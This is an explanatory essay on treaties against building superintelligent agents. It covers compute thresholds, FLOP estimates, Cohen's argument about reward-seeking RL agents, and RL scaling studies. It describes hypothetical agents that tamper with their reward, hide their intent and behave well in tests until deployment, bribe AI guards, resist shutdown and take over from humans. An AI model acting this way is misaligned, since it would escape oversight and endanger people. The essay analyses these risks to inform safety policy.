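# Agreeing not to build superintelligent agents, and the unknown compute threshold for dangerous reinforcement learning

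## What would be withheld, and what training compute measures

A superintelligent agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting in the world and outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive work. No developer claims to have one yet. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want AI companies and governments to agree not to build one, because they expect humans could not control it. Any such agreement has to specify which training it forbids, and many proposals do this by capping the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a model.

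### Agents, chatbots and narrow systems

Chess programs have played at a superhuman level for years, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. They are narrow AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI that performs only one specific task or a few very similar ones. A chess program can only play chess, even though it may find moves that no human would have foreseen.

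The worry is about systems that combine autonomy (how far a system acts without human direction), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle) and intelligence (how well it does them). Aguirre (2025) picks out these three properties in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building superintelligence. A chess program is strong only in intelligence. A chatbot adds generality but has little autonomy, since it supplies an answer and a person decides what to do with it. An agent takes the actions itself. Given the goal of repairing a faulty program, it opens files, runs commands, checks the results and tries again, with little or no human oversight. Systems range from passive tools to autonomous agents, and a superintelligent agent would be at the autonomous extreme while also exceeding the best human experts in all areas.

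A chatbot and an agent can run on the same model. Developers build agents by adding scaffolding, software that lets a model make plans, use tools and act on other computers. If an agreement covered only finished products, anyone with access to the underlying model could still turn it into an agent. That is a good reason to target training, the process that creates the model.

"Nearly all cognitive work" is also vaguer than it looks. Humans differ enormously, as Aguirre points out, and an AI system can be far ahead of them on one skill and behind on the next. In November 2026 OpenAI described its models resolving a series of long-open mathematical questions, but at the start of that year Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems still struggled to count the objects in a picture. There is no accepted test for when such uneven abilities amount to superintelligence. Counting arithmetic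 operations looks attractive partly because it avoids that question.

### Two stages of training

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters that turn an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the parameters by repeatedly changing them slightly in whichever direction improves some score.

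In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a very large body of text and other data into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each passage, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Predicting text well requires facts, grammar and a fair amount of reasoning, so the resulting "base model" has a great deal of ability, but it mostly just continues whatever text it receives.

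All training after that is post-training. It often starts with worked examples for the model to imitate, followed by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model to score higher. OpenAI describes post-training mainly as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created, but acknowledges that newer methods blur the boundary between the two phases. Researchers disagree about how much RL itself adds.

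Chess makes a single RL step easy to follow. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. For each puzzle, the model writes out several possible continuations and commits to a move. If the move is right, the opponent's reply appears and the model moves again. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Because the choice of tokens is partly random, repeated attempts at the same problem come out differently, and developers collect a group of them. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) used eight rollouts for each mathematics problem.

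The next step is to score the rollout. Shen and colleagues gave a rollout 1 if every move matched the known solution and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. For an agent repairing software, it can run the software's tests.

Both teams used an update rule called group relative policy optimisation, which compares each rollout's score with the average for its group. If three of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above average and each failure is 0.375 below. The algorithm changes the parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable, in proportion to these gaps. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every gap is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The updated model then generates the next batch of rollouts. Limozin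 and colleagues ran 500 of these steps, and Shen and colleagues ran between 1,000 and 5,000.

The score does not specify how to win, and training makes whatever worked more likely. The argument that very capable agents trained this way would be dangerous starts from this point. RL also depends heavily on the stage before it. Shen and colleagues note that a language model with random parameters would almost never succeed by chance, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Two developers could use the same amount of compute for RL and get very different agents because they started from different base models.

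### Counting the operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. An NVIDIA A100 chip, capable of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Aguirre calculates that if every person on Earth did one sum every five seconds, they would need around a billion years to match the training compute of large models in the range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

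The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for AI developers accept either of two common ways to estimate total training compute. One uses hardware data, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they achieved. The Commission's example is a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. At half the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

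The other way starts from the model, and anyone can do it on paper. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per parameter. To learn from the token, the algorithm must also work backwards through the network and find out how each parameter contributed to the error. That costs about 4 more. So:

- learning from a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter;
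- generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter.

Pretraining consists only of learning, so its compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. An RL step also requires compute to generate the rollouts that the model learns from. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a study of models that practised selling to simulated buyers, gives the compute for an RL step as 2 × parameters × tokens generated, plus 6 × parameters × tokens trained on.

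The rule counts only active parameters, because many large models use just part of the network to process each token. It also ignores the compute needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones, which is negligible for short texts but grows with length. The rule will therefore underestimate training compute for agents with very long rollouts.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, then has it generate 1 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains it on all the rollouts.

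| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 92% |
| RL: generating rollouts | 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² | 2 × 10²³ | 2% |
| RL: learning from them | 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² | 6 × 10²³ | 6% |
| Total | | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | |

RL uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 8% of the total training compute. All of the training, including RL, would take around 23 days on 10,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed.

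The 8% estimate rests on the generous assumption that the developer learns from every token the model generates. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports an experiment with an agent of about 8 billion parameters in which generation took 89% of the RL compute and learning took 11%, partly because the algorithm discarded every group of sixteen rollouts that had all received the same reward. Those percentages imply that about 24 tokens were read or written during rollouts for every token learned from. At that ratio, with the same 10¹² tokens of learning, RL on the invented model would take about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 38% of the total. One small experiment does not establish what happens at the largest scale, but it shows that the number of training tokens alone reveals little about RL compute.

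So the answer depends on which compute is counted. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of training data and keeps the best 10, all 100 count, and discarded rollouts would seem to count for the same reason. Compute used for safety tests or to train a separate model that does the scoring is excluded. The Commission tolerates an error of 30% either way. Either that margin or the discarded rollouts would be enough to put the invented model above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that EU law already uses.

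In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to count post-training compute, because fine-tuning then usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. That advice is now outdated, because by early 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting that capability gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

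### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies or the law forbids training, such as "no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP." A capability threshold is defined by what a system can do, regardless of how much compute went into it, such as "no system that can copy itself to other computers and evade shutdown." Capability thresholds are much closer to what people fear, yet regulators still use compute thresholds.

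They do so mainly because compute can be calculated before training starts, while capabilities can be measured only once there is a model to test. A developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data before training, and can then do the arithmetic in the table above. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), laws rely on compute mainly because it offers an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

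Compute also leaves physical traces. A single H100 would need more than 600 years to train the invented model, so training it quickly would take thousands of such chips, which few companies can make. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC fabricates them, and only ASML makes the machines this requires, according to the *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international ban on superintelligence. Heim and Koessler point out that an outside party, such as the owner of a data centre, can check how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's trade secrets.

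However, training compute is only a proxy for risk. Some models trained with enormous amounts of compute are harmless, while some trained with less may not be, and better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should be a first filter to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, and that tests of what those models can do should then determine the precautions.

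Using a compute threshold as a filter, followed by a test, seems sensible for ordinary regulation but transfers poorly to a prohibition. Somebody has to build the model before it can be tested, and if the danger is an agent that escapes human control, that may be too late. The tests are also becoming somewhat less reliable, since Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. The compute threshold in an agreement not to build superintelligent agents therefore has to do more than the thresholds in existing laws, because it must prevent the dangerous training run from starting, with no later check to correct a mistake.

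### Two open questions

MIRI presents getting rivals to hold back as a coordination problem. No state gains from an AI that turns against everyone, but each gains from more capable AI short of that point, and none wants to fall behind. Competing companies face much the same pressure. Each side would want to know that the others were keeping to the limit before it gave anything up.

Nobody knows how much RL compute, applied to which base model, would produce a superintelligent agent, so it is unclear where to set the limit. A cap on total compute does not solve this problem, because it counts operations used to predict text the same as operations used to practise reaching goals. If the developer of the invented model did ten times as much RL, total compute would rise by only about 73% under the original assumptions. A cap with room for that increase would allow a model with ten times as much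 training in pursuing goals.

A very low limit on training compute would make each party give up useful and profitable systems, which is a reason to refuse the agreement or cheat on it. A higher limit would be easier to accept, but if it were too high, it might permit the kind of agent the parties had agreed not to build.

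## The theoretical case against building highly capable reward-seeking agents

An agreement not to build superintelligent agents makes sense only if those agents would be hard to control. "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward," a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, gives the most explicit argument that agents trained with RL would be. Reward is the score that RL training increases. The paper concludes that, under certain assumptions, a capable enough agent would seize control of whatever supplies its reward and remove anything that threatened that control, including people. Cohen went through the assumptions one at a time in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

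### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

The argument starts by supposing that humans have a magic box displaying a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. This removes the problem of measuring the wrong thing. An engineer points a camera at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and sends it to the agent's computer as reward. The agent has to learn from experience which actions raise its reward.

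After a while, two hypotheses explain every reward the agent has received. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models. Past data cannot favour either hypothesis because the two numbers have always matched. The numbers would differ only if someone put a piece of paper with another number on it between the box and the camera.

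In real training, the reward might come from a person's rating or a software test, but it always passes through physical machinery before it reaches the agent, so the same ambiguity arises. Cohen is therefore not keen on the term "specification gaming", which suggests that developers could avoid the problem by specifying the goal more carefully.

### The six assumptions

The first assumption is that the agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human can. Cohen thinks hard tasks require this. For example, an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds each, must use the early rounds of each game to work out what earns points if it is to do well.

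The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, gathering information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. If one hypothesis were a billion times more likely than the other and only five rewards remained, a test would be a waste of time. If the two were about equally likely and the agent would be acting for years, an easy test would be worthwhile. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, so he does not regard it as inevitable, but he expects ordinary progress in RL to produce agents that satisfy it.

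Most of the dispute is about the third assumption, that the agent does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis. A chess program does have such a bias, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than "reward comes from a computer on Earth that simulates chess and records a win." It would never use a move to test the second idea. But an agent that does varied work in the world already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, and the camera hypothesis adds very little to that model.

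One interviewer suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that if people signal this with a button, the agent could still hold a slightly amended camera hypothesis, that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Enough such complications might stop the agent from considering the hypothesis at all, and he would like researchers to investigate this possibility.

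Fourth, the agent must give up little by experimenting, as is true of the test with the paper. The agent runs the test and its reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. From then on, the agent chooses actions to maximise the number the camera sees.

If the agent simply left the paper there, people would notice and switch it off. The interviewers objected that a clever agent could overwrite the reward in its own memory, which is much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that the agent would still face shutdown the next day. To secure reward over a long period, it would need to control everyone who might intervene. The chance of an interruption would never reach zero, so the agent could always use more energy to reduce it, for instance by building a defence against comets.

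A toy calculation shows when a takeover becomes the better plan. Suppose an agent earns an average reward of *r* per step by doing its job, and its training objective covers the next *H* steps. A takeover lasts *k* steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and it succeeds with probability *p*. Success brings a reward of 1 on every later step, while failure brings 0. The takeover has the higher expected reward when

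*p*(*H* − *k*) > *rH*.

If *r* is 0.9, *p* is 0.95 and *k* is 1,000, this holds for any horizon longer than 19,000 steps. If *p* is 0.85, it doesn't hold for any horizon, and the agent keeps doing its job. An agent could therefore behave well for years and then stop because its chance of success had risen, even though its goal had not changed.

The last two assumptions are about *p*. One is that some sequence of actions open to the agent would lead to a takeover, which Cohen considers probable if the agent can act in enough different ways. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win. Here the opponent is humanity, and the two compete for energy, among other things. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the paper, describes an agent that outcompetes people for energy and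 leaves none for growing food.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares a highly capable reward-seeking agent to a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but a grown grizzly can take the fish. The paper adds that an agent intending to seize its reward would have to hide this until it had a workable plan, so good behaviour beforehand would be weak evidence of safety.

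Cohen argues that using other AI systems as guards would not help much if the guards were also RL agents. The strongest agent could offer all of them maximal reward forever in exchange for doing nothing, which is more than humans could offer.

### Does training produce agents that seek reward?

All of this describes what would earn the most reward. It doesn't establish that training produces an agent that pursues reward, a step Alex Turner challenged in his post "Reward is not the optimization target." The *Hear This Idea* interviewers illustrated the objection with an analogy in which RL is less like giving a dog treats than like breeding from whichever dog in a litter performs best, where the dogs don't have to know that anyone is selecting them.

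*Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a blog post, raises a similar objection from psychology. Reinforcement makes a response more or less likely, and this works just as well if the learner doesn't value reinforcement. A system that did value it might do its job worse, because other sources of reward could distract it.

This fits the mechanics of RL on language models fairly well, since a model can improve without representing the score at all.

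Cohen replies that a capable agent often has to find out during a task what counts as success. A game-playing agent reads the score on the screen, and an assistant might rely on the user typing "perfect, that's great." Whatever we call such an observation, the agent treats it as information about its goal and could tamper with it. He also finds it implausible that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. Cohen says that someone who insists a chess program "just wants to win" is describing what he would call a system with an enormous bias towards the intended hypothesis.

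So the disagreement is largely about how strongly neural networks favour the intended interpretation of their rewards, and the 2022 argument does not settle that. Cohen's reply does not settle it either, because if tampering is impossible during training, an agent that pursues reward and one that pursues the task can behave identically and score the same. Training then favours neither, and the outcome depends on how the network generalises. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that an AI would presumably get no chance to tamper during training, but argues that tampering is still the uniquely correct way to generalise. That is true if "correct" means earning the most reward, but it does not show that training will produce an agent that generalises that way.

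There is some evidence that an agent may learn a goal other than its reward, as Turner's objection would lead one to expect. The same paper recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. But an agent with an accidental long-term goal would still have reasons to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. Turner's objection therefore casts more doubt on the prediction that agents will seize their reward than on the prediction that they will resist control.

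Humans look like another counterexample. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen attributes this to evolution being slow and acting only on situations that organisms have actually faced. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted us to them, whereas an RL algorithm with a good model of the world could train an agent on simulated situations before they occur.

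Another objection is that today's language models mostly imitate human text, with some RL added. Cohen largely agreed in a September 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy's podcast. He called such models reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones," and said their strength came from imitation. That was a reasonable description at the time, but it is less reassuring now because developers have since come to rely more on post-training for capability gains.

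A model trained to imitate humans may also be more capable than its output shows. Cohen said that predicting human writing extremely well could require superhuman cognition, even though the text produced would be only about as good as a human's. Retraining the model towards another objective might release the hidden ability, but he was unsure how easy that would be. If it is easy, a small amount of RL on a strong enough base model could produce a dangerous agent.

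### The 2024 proposal

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes a policy based on this argument. The policy targets long-term planning agents (LTPAs), defined as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. RL agents with long horizons are the central example, but the definition covers any system built to plan this way, whether or not it receives rewards.

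Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that some possible LTPAs would be "magnificent." But he said nobody knows how to build one that would be able to thwart human control and would not do so.

Tests cannot easily fill that gap. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's institute, asks how anyone could find out whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the opportunity to do so. A developer could build a simulated world and see whether the agent tries to escape from it. But an agent that recognised the simulation would have a strong reason to behave well until it was deployed. Cohen imagines hundreds of papers, over several years, showing that such simulations fool the most advanced agents of the day. Those papers would provide no evidence about the first agent able to recognise the simulation.

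This objection applies only to passed tests, which are weak evidence once an agent can recognise a test and has a reason to pass it. Failed tests are still useful evidence, and testing can still reveal what a system is able to do.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* concludes that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable LTPAs, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and require reporting. In the interview, Cohen suggested writing the definition into law, choosing proxies for capability, and relaxing the ban when researchers learn how to build such agents safely. He would exempt pure imitations of humans. He also suggested either restricting other countries' access to the necessary resources or signing treaties with them and verifying compliance.

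He admitted that the ban would catch some harmless systems. Part of the difficulty is that the definition doesn't put a number on the word "long." An agent trained to run a business for ten years would surely qualify, while one trained on tasks lasting an afternoon might not. Regulators would have to choose a cutoff in between, and developers would have a strong incentive to stay just below it.

### A condition without a number

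"Sufficiently capable" means able to escape human control. Cohen does not equate this with superintelligence, because how capable an agent must be to escape depends on the world it is in. People might build a world in which escape takes great intelligence, or they might "sleepwalk," as he put it, into one where an agent barely smarter than us could escape.

In the toy calculation, *p* therefore depends on both the agent and its surroundings. Better computer security would lower it, while connecting more factories, power stations and bank accounts to AI agents would probably raise it. A model that was safely below the danger threshold when it was trained could later exceed it without any further training, and a treaty limit would need revision as the world's defences changed.

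*Position* (2025), which proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, argues that training compute is an inadequate proxy when an agent's abilities come mainly from computation during use.

The theory gives no way to estimate how many FLOP correspond to the ability to escape. The closest thing to an estimate comes from the 2024 interview, where Cohen described a ceiling below which people could be confident that no model posed a real risk. He suggested "10 to the 20 something" FLOP, then "maybe 10 to the 30 something," and added that we would see how the next few years went.

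Taken literally, "10 to the 20 something" runs from 10²⁰ to just under 10³⁰ FLOP. One A100 chip at peak speed performs 10²⁰ operations in less than four days. Reaching 10³⁰ would take about 64 million H100s running for a year at half their peak speed. The first of Cohen's two ranges includes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. His remark was offhand, so it would be unfair to treat it as an estimate, and he called FLOP a rough and crude measure. Still, the remark shows how little the theory constrains the number.

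He was also talking about total training compute, which combines text prediction with practice at pursuing goals, although his argument is about what the training optimises. This suggests a separate limit on long-horizon RL. But that limit could not be the same for every model, because abilities hidden in a strong base model might reduce the amount of RL needed.

Cohen's cautious rule for choosing the ceiling would forbid training LTPAs with any amount of compute for which nobody can rule out an ability to escape. Under that rule, the less people know about which amounts are safe, the lower the limit. Someone who thinks the 2022 assumptions are unlikely to hold would see little reason to give up the training it forbids.

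### Safer training methods and their cost

Cohen's preferred alternative is imitation learning, in which a system predicts what a human would do and does that. He told Hear This Idea that no human has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an egregious error. Bengio and colleagues, who include Cohen, are less confident. They argue that a system that merely imitated human goals could still outdo people by running many copies of itself that exchange information very quickly, and that ordinary human self-preservation or moral flaws would then be dangerous.

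A drawback of imitation is that it aims only at human-level performance. A method called quantilization tries to do better by imitating a person on an exceptionally good day, for example by sampling only from the best 1% of what that person might do. Cohen warns against making that fraction too small. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator might give a bizarre action a one-in-a-million probability because it cannot rule the action out. Selecting the best one-in-a-trillion outcome would then allow such actions, and the system would in effect be an optimiser again.

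Myopia shortens the horizon instead. In the toy calculation, no takeover is worthwhile if *H* is smaller than *k*. Cohen's version puts the agent and a human operator in a sealed room. When the operator presses the button to leave, the agent's episode ends before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect the reward it is maximising. The agent can still learn from all its earlier episodes. However, it can benefit the outside world only through what the operator understands, and it cannot deal directly with a fast-moving economy. Without the room, even a one-hour horizon might fail if the agent could break the clock that ends the hour.

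Pessimism makes an agent wary of anything new. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which believes a large negative reward, −*L*, is possible. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel scheme and much to lose. If it assigns probability *q* to receiving −*L* forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*q*. A trusted mentor, human or AI, takes over once the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. With *L* = 999, a *q* of 0.2% is enough to trigger the handover.

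They prove that the share of steps on which this agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor approaches zero over time, even though mentors act less and less often. They also prove that if *L* is large enough, the agent's own optimising policy will never be the first to cause any event that a short computer program could recognise. The required *L* doubles with every extra bit in that program, so protection against disasters that are complicated to describe requires an extremely cautious agent.

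The guarantee is impressive, but the agent cannot distinguish good novelty from bad, so it also avoids some superhuman achievements that its mentors could not manage. No real computer can run the agent exactly as defined. Ebtekar and Cohen also concede that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

Other researchers have tried changing the RL objective. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Hutter co-wrote three years before his paper with Cohen, sets out design principles meant to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward.

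Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding agency altogether with a "Scientist AI", which would have one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Developers would train it to explain the world, including human behaviour, but not to pursue goals in it. It could help scientists with research and help developers design more capable systems safely. It could also serve as a guardrail for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

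Scientist AI might not stay non-agentic. In a LessWrong discussion of the plan, *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a critic pointed out that describing even a language model as merely predicting the next token reveals little about how it will behave. A powerful generator of hypotheses would probably form some about itself, and errors in its model of the world could work like persistent goals. Bengio and colleagues propose several safeguards against this, such as a training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world. Even if those worked, a developer might turn the predictor into an agent by connecting it to planning software. Scientist AI would give the parties to an agreement something valuable to build instead of agents, but they would still need a rule against converting it into one.

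In his March talk *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) said that pessimism, imitation and myopia all appear to unavoidably reduce a system's capability. He inferred that international coordination would be necessary to avoid a race to the bottom, since a company that adopted a safer method alone would risk losing to one that did not. Nobody has proved that every safe method must be less capable, and the size of the loss is unknown. Ebtekar and Cohen say it will take experiments to find out whether their agent can be both safe enough and useful enough for real work. Companies might accept a small loss with little outside pressure, but a large one would give each of them a strong reason to cheat on an agreement.

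## Scaling studies: how capability grows with reinforcement learning compute

Theory places the danger point only within a range of many orders of magnitude, and measurement might narrow that range. A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to small training runs to predict how well a larger run will do. Developers have used scaling laws for pretraining since about 2020, and in 2025 researchers began fitting them to large RL runs on language models. Negotiators could set a compute limit directly from such an equation if it predicted the ability to escape human control, but the published ones predict scores on maths problems, chess puzzles and video games.

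### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They held back 1,000 of about 53,000 maths problems with checkable answers and trained the model on the rest. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-back problem 16 times, and they used the average pass rate to measure its progress.

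Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the pass rate rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The equation they fitted is

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ)

where *C* is the RL compute so far and *R* is the pass rate. *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start and *A* is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. *M* is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain. *B* sets how steep the climb is.

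For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 50,000. The actual pass rates followed the prediction closely. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same early data, it implied that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the pass rate was levelling off at about 65%.

The fitted values differ a good deal between runs, as these four from Khatri and colleagues illustrate:

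| Run | *M* (GPU-hours) | *B* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard recipe | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Same model, longer answers allowed | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Same model, larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Repeat runs suggest a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling, so most of these gaps are probably real. In an earlier version of the recipe, just computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes that did best with little compute had lower ceilings and fell behind as compute increased.

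### Extrapolating the longest run

The 100,000 GPU-hour run used the larger batches. With that run's values, the equation gives the share of the total gain it had made at any point. At 50,000 GPU-hours, (10,909/50,000)^1.70 is about 0.075, so the share is 1/1.075, or 93%. The share is 97.7% at 100,000 GPU-hours and would be 99.95% at a million.

Ten times more RL compute would therefore add about the last 2.2% of the gain. Even if the model had started from a pass rate of zero, that would raise its pass rate by only about 1.4 percentage points, less than the margin of error on the ceiling.

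Converting this run to FLOP takes some guesswork. The chips were NVIDIA GB200s, which peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes that chips achieve 5–20% of their peak during RL, compared with 15–35% during pretraining, because generating rollouts uses them less efficiently. On that assumption, the run used between 4.5 × 10²² and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 2% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

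The equation holds only for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, so its ceiling is not a limit on what RL can produce. The curve flattens partly because the model is running out of things to learn from those problems, and a developer who saw it flatten would bring in harder ones or start from a better base model. The curve therefore doesn't show that a million GPU-hours of RL is hardly more dangerous than 100,000.

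### Base models, recipes and environments

How much the base model matters is clearest in the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, who ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining. Most of their runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute:

*R* = *f*(pretraining loss) + *g* × (log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *C*ref)

Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount, *g*, to the pass rate. Base models with lower pretraining loss, meaning they predicted held-out data better, had higher pass rates at a fixed reference amount of RL compute, *C*ref. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.99 when *C*ref was 10²⁰ FLOP. The slope *g* rose with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths followed the same pattern.

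The same amount of RL compute therefore improves a better base model more, and does so faster. If these small experiments carry over to the largest models, a limit on RL compute alone would become more permissive every time pretraining improved. Developers would also have a growing incentive to use as much RL compute as the limit allowed. For Shen and colleagues' 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

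It is hard to tell in advance whether RL has a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both the S-curve and the straight line to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, and both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included coding problems flattened as the S-curve predicted. Predictions for maths tests held up well, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. A pass rate cannot rise in a straight line forever, but early data may not show where it will start to flatten.

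The same study found that gains in one subject do not consistently carry over to others. Identical maths training of two base models, Qwen and Gemma, raised one model's score and lowered the other's on many unrelated tests.

The same amount of compute can also produce different results depending on how developers divide it. For *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours on experiments that varied the number of problems per step, the attempts at each problem and the number of steps. As the compute budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off, at a point that depended on the base model and the problems. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) also counts the compute needed to score the attempts, which comes out of the same budget.

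The longest extrapolation comes from much simpler agents. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained networks from scratch on two video games, without pretraining on text. They fitted their scaling laws mainly to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and predicted performance at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Their predictions of game scores were poor. They predicted Elo ratings, which rank agents by how often each outscores the others, far more accurately, although both agents still fell about 80 points short of their predicted ratings.

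In Craftax, one of the games, the player descends through a series of dungeons. Agents first learned to fight enemies on the surface. With more training, they learned to enter the first dungeon and largely stopped fighting, since they no longer needed to. During this switch, a smaller network briefly outperformed a larger one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that no single law may apply across all environments. Their result also suggests that a smooth overall trend can be misleading, because particular skills, perhaps including the ability to defeat human oversight, can appear or vanish without disrupting it.

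### New abilities or more reliable ones

The first section mentioned a dispute over how much RL itself adds. One way to test how much it adds is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,024 tries, RL that makes it succeed on the first try has mostly made an existing ability more reliable.

Reinforcement learning (RL) seems both to make models more reliable on problems they can already solve and to extend the range of problems they can solve. In maths, Cheng, Huang and colleagues usually found that RL raised success on a single try but reduced the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries. On the BoxNet puzzle, which the base model rarely solved, maths training raised Qwen's single-try rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and its 1,024-try rate from 34% to 51%. Shen and colleagues found that RL on easy chess puzzles mainly strengthened moves the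 model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led the model to correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

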